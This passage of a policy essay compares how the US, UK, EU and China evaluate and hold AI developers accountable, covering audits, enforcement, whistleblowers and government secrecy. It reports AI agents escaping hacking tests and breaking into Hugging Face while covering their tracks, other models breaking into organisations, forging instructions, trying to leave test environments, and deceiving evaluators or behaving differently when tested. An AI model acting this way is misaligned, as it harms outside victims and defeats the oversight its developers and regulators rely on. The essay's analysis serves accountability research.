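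The mandatory standard for agent safety that China is preparing would give all these testers the same criteria. TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 and made agents one of its priorities for the year. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of the vice-chairs comes from CAICT. People who know how to test models are likely to write better standards, but they are badly placed to notice what their own standard leaves out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a similar overlap in the United States. A June 2026 executive order there has the director of the National Security Agency both set the secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it.

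### Scoring the four arrangements

| What the evaluator needs | United States: CAISI | United Kingdom: AISI | European Union: AI Office | China: CAC and CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Freedom to publish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power to compel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Lowest score** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

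Another assessor could score several of these a point higher or lower. China gets 1 for the power to compel because it can require a content assessment, but CAICT's tests are voluntary. Nobody gets 2 for independence. All these evaluators are to some degree financially independent of the companies, but each belongs to, or works closely with, a government that wants its own AI industry to do well.

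When the parts of a system depend on one another, its weakest score should decide its ranking. On that basis, the EU and China rank above the United States and Britain. This is harsh on Britain's AISI, which probably does the best testing of the four. Its score of zero is also the easiest to fix, because parliament could give it a right of access in a short statute. The EU has already passed its statute and must now build up expertise, which takes longer.

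### Mandatory audits in the American states

California, New York and Illinois all considered requiring developers to pay for an outside check, but only Illinois adopted the requirement. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, according to CSIS. New York's RAISE Act started with an audit requirement, but legislators dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Both states' laws still require developers to disclose whether outsiders took part.

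From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and their internal controls, according to Skadden. They have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The report must explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest.

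Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They argued that it was too early to require audits when there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern calls this argument weak, partly because everyone has until 2028 to prepare. That seems right, because few people will train as AI auditors before anybody has to hire one.

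NYU Stern also replies that the audit is modest, because it checks only whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. This makes the audit feasible but limits what it can achieve. If Larkspur were large enough to come under the law, the auditor would find that it had kept its promise, since 48 is below 50, and the hospital would still be open to attack. Some frameworks are also too vague to audit. In NYU Stern's example, a company says it "may" ask outside experts for their views, so it complies whether or not it asks them.

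The developer also chooses its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The state could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them.

### Monitors inside companies

The federal government has also moved towards outside checks, though without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to ensure those controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to see that problems are fixed.

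Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, presents the AI accord as an agreement to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. The columnist would also have them check that companies spend at least 75% of their computing on serving customers and researchers rather than on AI that improves itself. The accord promises much less. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. The column also described the evaluators in mid-November as already in place. The White House did not announce until December that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January, according to Stan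 (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Permanent monitors would still be worth having. American nuclear power stations have government inspectors who work on site. A monitor working at Larkspur would have known that the testers got only four days, while an auditor reading the paperwork a year later might never find out. A monitor could also watch experiments on unreleased models, which matters because tests timed for a launch come too late for accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents.

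Some of the resistance to outside evaluation concerns who the evaluators would be. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. According to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, these ties nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". He may be right about some forecasts of catastrophe, where there is little to measure, but this is a poor objection to asking how long a test lasted or what the model scored.

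Monitors also create a security risk, because each additional person who can see a model's weights or a company's research plans might leak them. The Illinois bill allows limits on copying for this reason. Monitors may also start to think like the company staff they work alongside, as the Dutch oversight boards that Bovens and colleagues studied seem to have done. Moving monitors between companies every couple of years would reduce this, though each new monitor would need months to learn how the company works.

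### Evaluations across borders

Governments also test foreign models, often without needing the developer's permission when the weights are open. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions meant to hijack them as agents based on the American models.

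CAISI tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each estimate favors its source, as one would expect, but the two are close enough to be useful, and both put the US ahead.

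In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

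The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Larkspur's hospital should take that one success seriously, because criminals can try more than ten times. But the simulated network had no defenders and a planted way in.

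The evaluators also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities, so this result can't be used to compare the two countries' safeguards.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests Chinese and American models and scores their risk in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the platform's first edition, reports that the highest risk score of any model rose over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures describe only the highest-scoring model in each area, so the typical model may have changed much less. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. Scores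 for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early, then fell in some areas.

Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. After the platform's second version came out in July, the newsletter reported that the risk scores had risen severalfold. Some of that rise could come from changes in the platform, so it would be unwise to treat the old and new figures as a single series.

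### Whether to trust a tester with a national interest

When CAISI released its first DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His boast gives readers a reason to ask who chose the tests, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

National interest probably affects which tests an institute chooses more than how it calculates the results. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A test built around one government's claims will naturally flag models from that country, and a Chinese institute could easily write a similar test around the American government's claims. By contrast, buyers in any country would want to know the result of the hijacking test.

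Results deserve more trust when they go against the tester's own side. Concordia gave American models the better scores with no patriotic reason to do so, and DeepSeek admitted that it was behind, which it had no commercial reason to do. CAISI could earn the same trust by publishing what it finds in the American models it tests and naming those models.

Outsiders can check some of these results. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days of the joint assessment, and ExploitBench is public, so a laboratory in Brazil could rerun that part of the test. It could not do the same for the closed American models, because their public versions have safeguards on. The American results, which make the United States look good, are therefore harder to verify.

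Public tests also have a drawback, because developers can train on them. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale held back the data so that models could not have seen it. Secrecy makes the scores more meaningful but harder for anyone else to check. To allow a check without publishing the questions, evaluators in two countries could share them and run them on the same models. CAISI and AISI could do this readily, but their governments are allies, and agreement between the United States and China would convince far more people. Zhou Bowen has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. That looks feasible for tests of whether agents resist hijacking, but it will be much harder for tests on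 weapons and hacking, because anyone who sees the questions learns what a government fears.

Evaluators' funding can also compromise their independence. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the American government's secret evaluations. The centres' government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. This would protect the results from the companies' influence, but not from that of the government, which pays the centres.

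Even a tester with no stake in the result can be wrong, because the model may behave deceptively. Singer and colleagues cite developers' own reports of models that deceived people, pretended to share human values or got round oversight. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding none may mean that the model is safe, that the test was weak or that the model behaved differently because it was being tested. More time and deeper access are the main ways to tell these explanations apart.

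## What happens after a failure or a breach

Outside testers or an accident may reveal that a model is dangerous, but its developer won't be held accountable unless some forum can act. The European Commission can fine a developer heavily and take its model off the market. California can sue for much smaller sums, and Chinese regulators can order a service to stop. The United Kingdom relies on older laws. Its data-protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and Ofcom up to 10%, but only for breaches of data-protection or online-safety law. If criminals used Larkspur's model to break into a British hospital, neither regulator would have an obvious case against Larkspur.

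### Fines and orders in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Mondaq, a provider faces the same maximum fine if it ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, which reduces the incentive to hide a breach.

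The European Commission imposes fines late in the process. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough. It can then request information, evaluate the model itself and order corrections. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that lets companies see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam therefore expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

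The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 1 September it confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but it gave no sending date. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) was already reporting the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

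In some of the requests, which concerned safety, the Commission asked selected developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission also asked what access outside evaluators get and what companies do with the evaluators' recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that some developers received no request because her officials were already in close dialogue with them.

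The requests to more than 30 companies were about training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the summary of training content that the Act requires and had not joined the informal dialogues. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had already found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. Of the five summaries it reviewed, four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

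Small open-source teams managed to write a summary, so cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies. The Act's grace period for older models is a better excuse, but it does not cover models released since August 2025. The summary requirement had applied for a year before any company had to answer a formal question about it.

The AI Office may also be short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the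 few developers with the most capable models. Pursuing 30 companies over missing summaries doesn't obviously fit that advice, although checking whether a document exists takes far less work than examining a safety framework.

The AI Office also faces political pressure, because most of the companies it would want to fine are American. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

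### Penalties, subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large frontier developers are liable. Tansy, with $300 million in revenue, must report critical incidents in California but would not owe this penalty if it failed to report them.

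The attorney general can also act when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, and this power may matter more than the reporting rules. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. But the statute requires a framework to cover risks from models the company uses internally, so the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Virkkunen said in November that several American states, which she did not name, were investigating the summer's incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

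At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began an inquiry in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

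The FTC's power to get information is strong, because a court can enforce its subpoenas, but its sanctions are weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so it obtains an order that the company must obey for many years and seeks fines if the company breaks it. The FTC's authority over deception also gives developers another reason to avoid firm promises. If Larkspur advertised that it tested every model for a month and then gave its testers four days, the FTC might have a case, but it would have none if Larkspur had advertised nothing.

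Injured people and their families can also sue. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans. OpenAI denied responsibility.

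These cases let the people with the most direct complaint take it to court themselves, which most AI statutes do not. Before an American trial, each side can also force the other to hand over internal documents. But a settlement ends this process, often before the public has seen the documents, and the company may pay without explaining what it did. Lawsuits also work best when one identifiable person has suffered a serious injury. If a hospital closed for a week, each patient would find it hard to prove how Larkspur had harmed them.

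### Campaigns and removals in China

Much Chinese enforcement takes the form of campaigns, in which the CAC names a problem and local offices and platforms spend some months clearing it up. A law firm's review of 2025, on Mondaq, describes two that affected AI. One dealt with recommendation algorithms, including their use to charge loyal customers more. The other dealt with misuse of AI, first checking developers for unfiled models and poor control of training data, then turning to people who used AI to spread rumours, make pornography, impersonate others or run fake accounts.

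Shanghai's internet regulator directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, to clean up their sites. By June 2025 the city's platforms had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. No other system in this comparison has published removals on that scale. These figures measure effort, but not how many of the items were harmful, how many removals were mistakes, or how much of the material came back.

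Regulators also summon individual companies. In June 2025 Shanghai's regulator summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with invented characters, because the characters produced vulgar content. It told them to fix their moderation at once and to protect minors. A year earlier, the regulator in Chongqing had ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI because they had not filed their models or passed a security assessment.

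The fines can be tiny, and suspending updates to a service would hurt a large company far more. A company that fails to publish the basic rules of its recommendation algorithm first gets a warning. If it refuses to correct the failure, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend updates to the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The review found no case in which a regulator had used this penalty, since the authorities were still getting companies to comply.

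Critics call Chinese enforcement selective, because officials choose the topic and the moment, and a company cannot easily predict which breaches they will punish. The cases in the review partly support this. Regulators punished small services, while Xiaohongshu and Bilibili appear as helpers in the clean-up. None of the cases concerned a dangerous capability. However, small companies may break the filing rules more often because they have fewer compliance staff. To distinguish this from favouritism, an assessor would need to know which complaints the regulators received and dropped.

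All regulators choose their cases, including the AI Office, which sent its safety requests to only some developers. This selection is a bigger worry where outsiders have little chance to challenge it. China has some outward accountability, because its courts hear private claims against AI companies. In one case, a court held a Hangzhou platform partly responsible after users trained image generators on the character Ultraman. But the review finds that such cases mostly concern copyright and people's rights to their own face and voice.

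### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

In mid-July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during its own tests, after an error left supposedly isolated systems connected to the internet.

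| When (2026) | Who learned or asked | What | Under which duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The public | That someone had broken into Hugging Face, first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI | No federal duty to tell the public |
| 30 July | The public | That Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations | No federal duty to tell the public |
| By early November | AI Office | Incident reports from both companies | EU AI Act |
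| August | AI Office | Asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring | EU power to request information |
| October | AI Office | Asked both companies about the breaches and any effect on European organisations | The same |
| By mid-October | FTC | Demanded documents on safety incidents | Subpoena |
| 6 November | AI Office | Asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe | EU power to request information |

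The public therefore learned of both incidents through voluntary disclosure. OpenAI could hardly have kept its incident secret, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of openness, although it came within weeks of OpenAI's, when a later leak would have looked especially bad.

The EU's reporting duty worked less well than the table suggests. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but her officials still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said one reason was that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A short reporting deadline does not help when the developer has not noticed the incident.

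The AI Office acted gradually. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, from Euronews. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. In its November questions, the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as well as the number of incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

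Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Nearly five months after the intrusion, the Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 supports this approach because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would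 mean little if it excluded everything before launch. The companies can answer that an exemption for testing should cover an accident during a test. The Commission seems to have the better argument, but a court may have to decide.

The companies may also object to any fine for what happened before 2 August, because the Act's duties applied in July but the Commission could not impose fines until that date. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, told Soares that the timing was "an uncomfortable coincidence" and that Europe had responded with silence. The question of what the companies have changed since July avoids this objection, because it concerns conduct that the Commission can now punish.

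Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and money for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A company that depends on good relations with AI developers may also be reluctant to sue one.

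Instead, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. On 29 September it asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the intrusion serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

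The suit faces two main obstacles. The first is that LASST was not a victim of the break-in, so it argues that it was harmed by diverting staff to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's more plausible. The harder problem is that the state's computer-crime law covers people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, and OpenAI can say that nobody there knew. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, replies that a law should not stop applying because an AI system carried out the act. If the court disagrees, a company could escape this law by not monitoring its agents, which would discourage companies from monitoring them.

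OpenAI changed its conduct before any authority penalised it. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed the company's AI development, and later that month OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns. Bad publicity, the risk of lawsuits and alarm inside the company could each explain these decisions. The Commission's questions may also have contributed, but the order of events gives no reason to think they were decisive.

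### Whether a Chinese equivalent would stay secret

Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the public might never hear of a similar incident at a Chinese company. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. In the OpenAI case, the public first heard from the victim. A Chinese victim would also report to the authorities, so the public would be less likely to learn of the incident from either the company or the victim.

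The difference between the two countries' laws is smaller than this suggests, as Colville acknowledges, because American federal law does not require public disclosure either. Chinese companies have also published embarrassing admissions. DeepSeek wrote that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub, although the company had denied it access, and tried to forge official instructions. Researchers at Alibaba reported in September that their Qwen3.8 had tried to leave its test environment, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try. These papers show that Chinese companies will describe bad behaviour that stays inside their own systems, but none describes harm to another company, which would be much more damaging to admit.

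Whether the public learns of such an incident depends a lot on who the victim is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American developer and an American victim each have a 60% chance of disclosing it, and that the two decide independently. The public would then learn of it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If a Chinese developer and a Chinese victim each had a 30% chance of disclosing it, the figure would fall to 51%. With a Chinese developer and an American victim, it would be 72%.

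Many of the websites that agents visit for answers are foreign. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have told the public, as it did in July, provided it could work out where the intrusion came from. Colville's argument is therefore strongest for an incident with a Chinese victim, which could well stay secret. No outside evaluator has produced evidence that a Chinese model has broken into another company during training or testing.

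### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if what it gains exceeds the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. Suppose Larkspur has grown to a turnover of $20 billion and now trains models large enough for SB 53 to apply. It can launch a month early by skipping a test its safety framework promises, and the extra month is worth $50 million, which is only 3% of a month's turnover.

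| | European Union | California, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $600 million | $1 million |
| Expected penalty if the chance is 10% | $60 million | $100,000 |
| Chance at which the breach stops paying | 8.3% | None, since even certain punishment costs less than the gain |

The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's. At a 10% chance of a penalty, skipping the test would on average lose Larkspur money in the EU and make it a large profit in California. The attorney general could count more than one violation, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. But it would take 50 violations to cancel the gain if a penalty were certain, and 500 if the chance were 10%.

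Maximum fines, however, make the EU's penalties look stronger than they are in practice. The €890 million fine against Google was about a quarter of one per cent of its parent company's annual revenue, while the law allows 10%. If the Commission set fines under the AI Act in the same proportion, Larkspur would pay about $15 million, and skipping the test would be profitable even if it were certain to be caught.

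An order to withdraw a model could deter more than a fine. If Larkspur earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $1 billion in revenue. A 10% chance of such an order would outweigh the $50 million gain. Weijdema similarly argues that, under the Act, companies should worry more about being told to stop than about paying. Suspension is the main financial threat in China too, where the fine for hiding an algorithm's rules would be negligible for Larkspur. American authorities can also force a model off the market, as they did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but they used export law. SB 53 gives California no such power.

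The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the consciences of the people who run the company, all of which make a breach less attractive. It also treats the chance of a penalty as a single number, when it has at least two parts. A 10% chance could mean that a regulator discovers three in ten breaches and penalises a third of those. Political pressure from Washington might reduce the share of discovered breaches that the Commission penalises, while the share it discovers depends largely on people inside the companies.

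### Protection for people who report

If whistleblowers raised the share of breaches discovered from three in ten to six in ten, Larkspur's expected penalty at the EU maximum would double from $60 million to $120 million. In California it would rise from $100,000 to $200,000, still far below the gain. A whistleblower there can do more by giving the attorney general evidence for a public lawsuit or the FTC a reason to make inquiries.

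The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened. The first is for whistleblowers who work with a provider. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security. The second is for companies that build products on another company's model. The third is a general complaint tool, but it does not accept complaints about providers' duties for general-purpose models, so the hospital's patients could not use it to complain that Larkspur had assessed its model's risks badly. The hospital could not use it for that either, though it could use the second channel if it had built its own system on the model.

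The head of testing at Larkspur thinks four days was too short. In the EU, she could report a breach of Article 55, which requires the company to evaluate its model properly. The Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, so her employer may not dismiss her for reporting. The law also protects contractors. It would help her much less if she worked in San Francisco, because European employment law doesn't normally cover American jobs. Most people who know about frontier models' failures work outside the EU.

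SB 53 gives her limited protection in California. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes her but not a salesman who overheard the story or an outside contractor. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the statute or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. If Larkspur's framework never promised more than four days of testing, the company may not have broken the statute. A hospital break-in is also far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe, so the law might not protect her. SB 53 does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed, which may be enough if the company listens.

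British law would suit her complaint better. It protects workers who disclose a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger is catastrophic. But it most readily protects disclosures to the employer or to a regulator responsible for the subject, and Britain has no regulator for frontier models. In China she could report Larkspur to the CAC, which has the power to act and could keep the matter secret.

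## Who holds the government to account

Governments fund AI, buy it, decide who may release it and sometimes switch it off, and they can do any of these things badly. Bovens's definition of accountability applies to governments too, so somebody must be able to ask ministers and agencies why they acted, judge the answer and impose consequences.

Suppose that after the hospital break-in, the government orders Larkspur to withdraw its model. Several checks would help show whether this was a sensible precaution or a favour to a competitor. Published criteria would let Larkspur and Tansy know what makes a model too dangerous to sell. Written reasons would let Larkspur dispute the facts, for instance by showing that the criminals had used a different model. A court could cancel an order that went beyond the law, and a parliamentary committee could question the minister. An independent auditor could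 check a year of such orders to see whether officials had treated similar companies alike. Journalists and charities could find what the others had missed, if they could get the documents.

These checks depend on one another. A court has little to review if the government gave no reasons, and an auditor can't test for consistency if nobody wrote down the criteria.

### America's unpublished testing framework

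On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order states that it does not impose a licensing requirement, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

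White House officials finished the framework for testing AI models by the start of August, then told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Others in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developers have to release the results or reveal who took part.

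Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the non-profit that month, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October officials withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

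Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test would show foreign governments what the United States can detect, and developers could train their models on it. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that there is not much to hide yet, because the framework mainly gives the government an early look at what is coming. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know the framework's legal basis or who the trusted partners are. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing or capability, which would let developers know whether the review applies to them with little harm to security.

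In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also expected freedom-of-information requests to fail, and so far they mostly have. However, the lawsuit did make officials list the documents they hold, and a judge can still inspect them. Congress can ask the GAO for an audit without the order providing for one. Both routes take months, while a model's review takes at most 30 days.

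*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what is still unknown about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AISI depends on American companies for early access to models.

### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that no foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The restriction covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check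 its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response to the problem had led to the controls. Another told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government published no evidence. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

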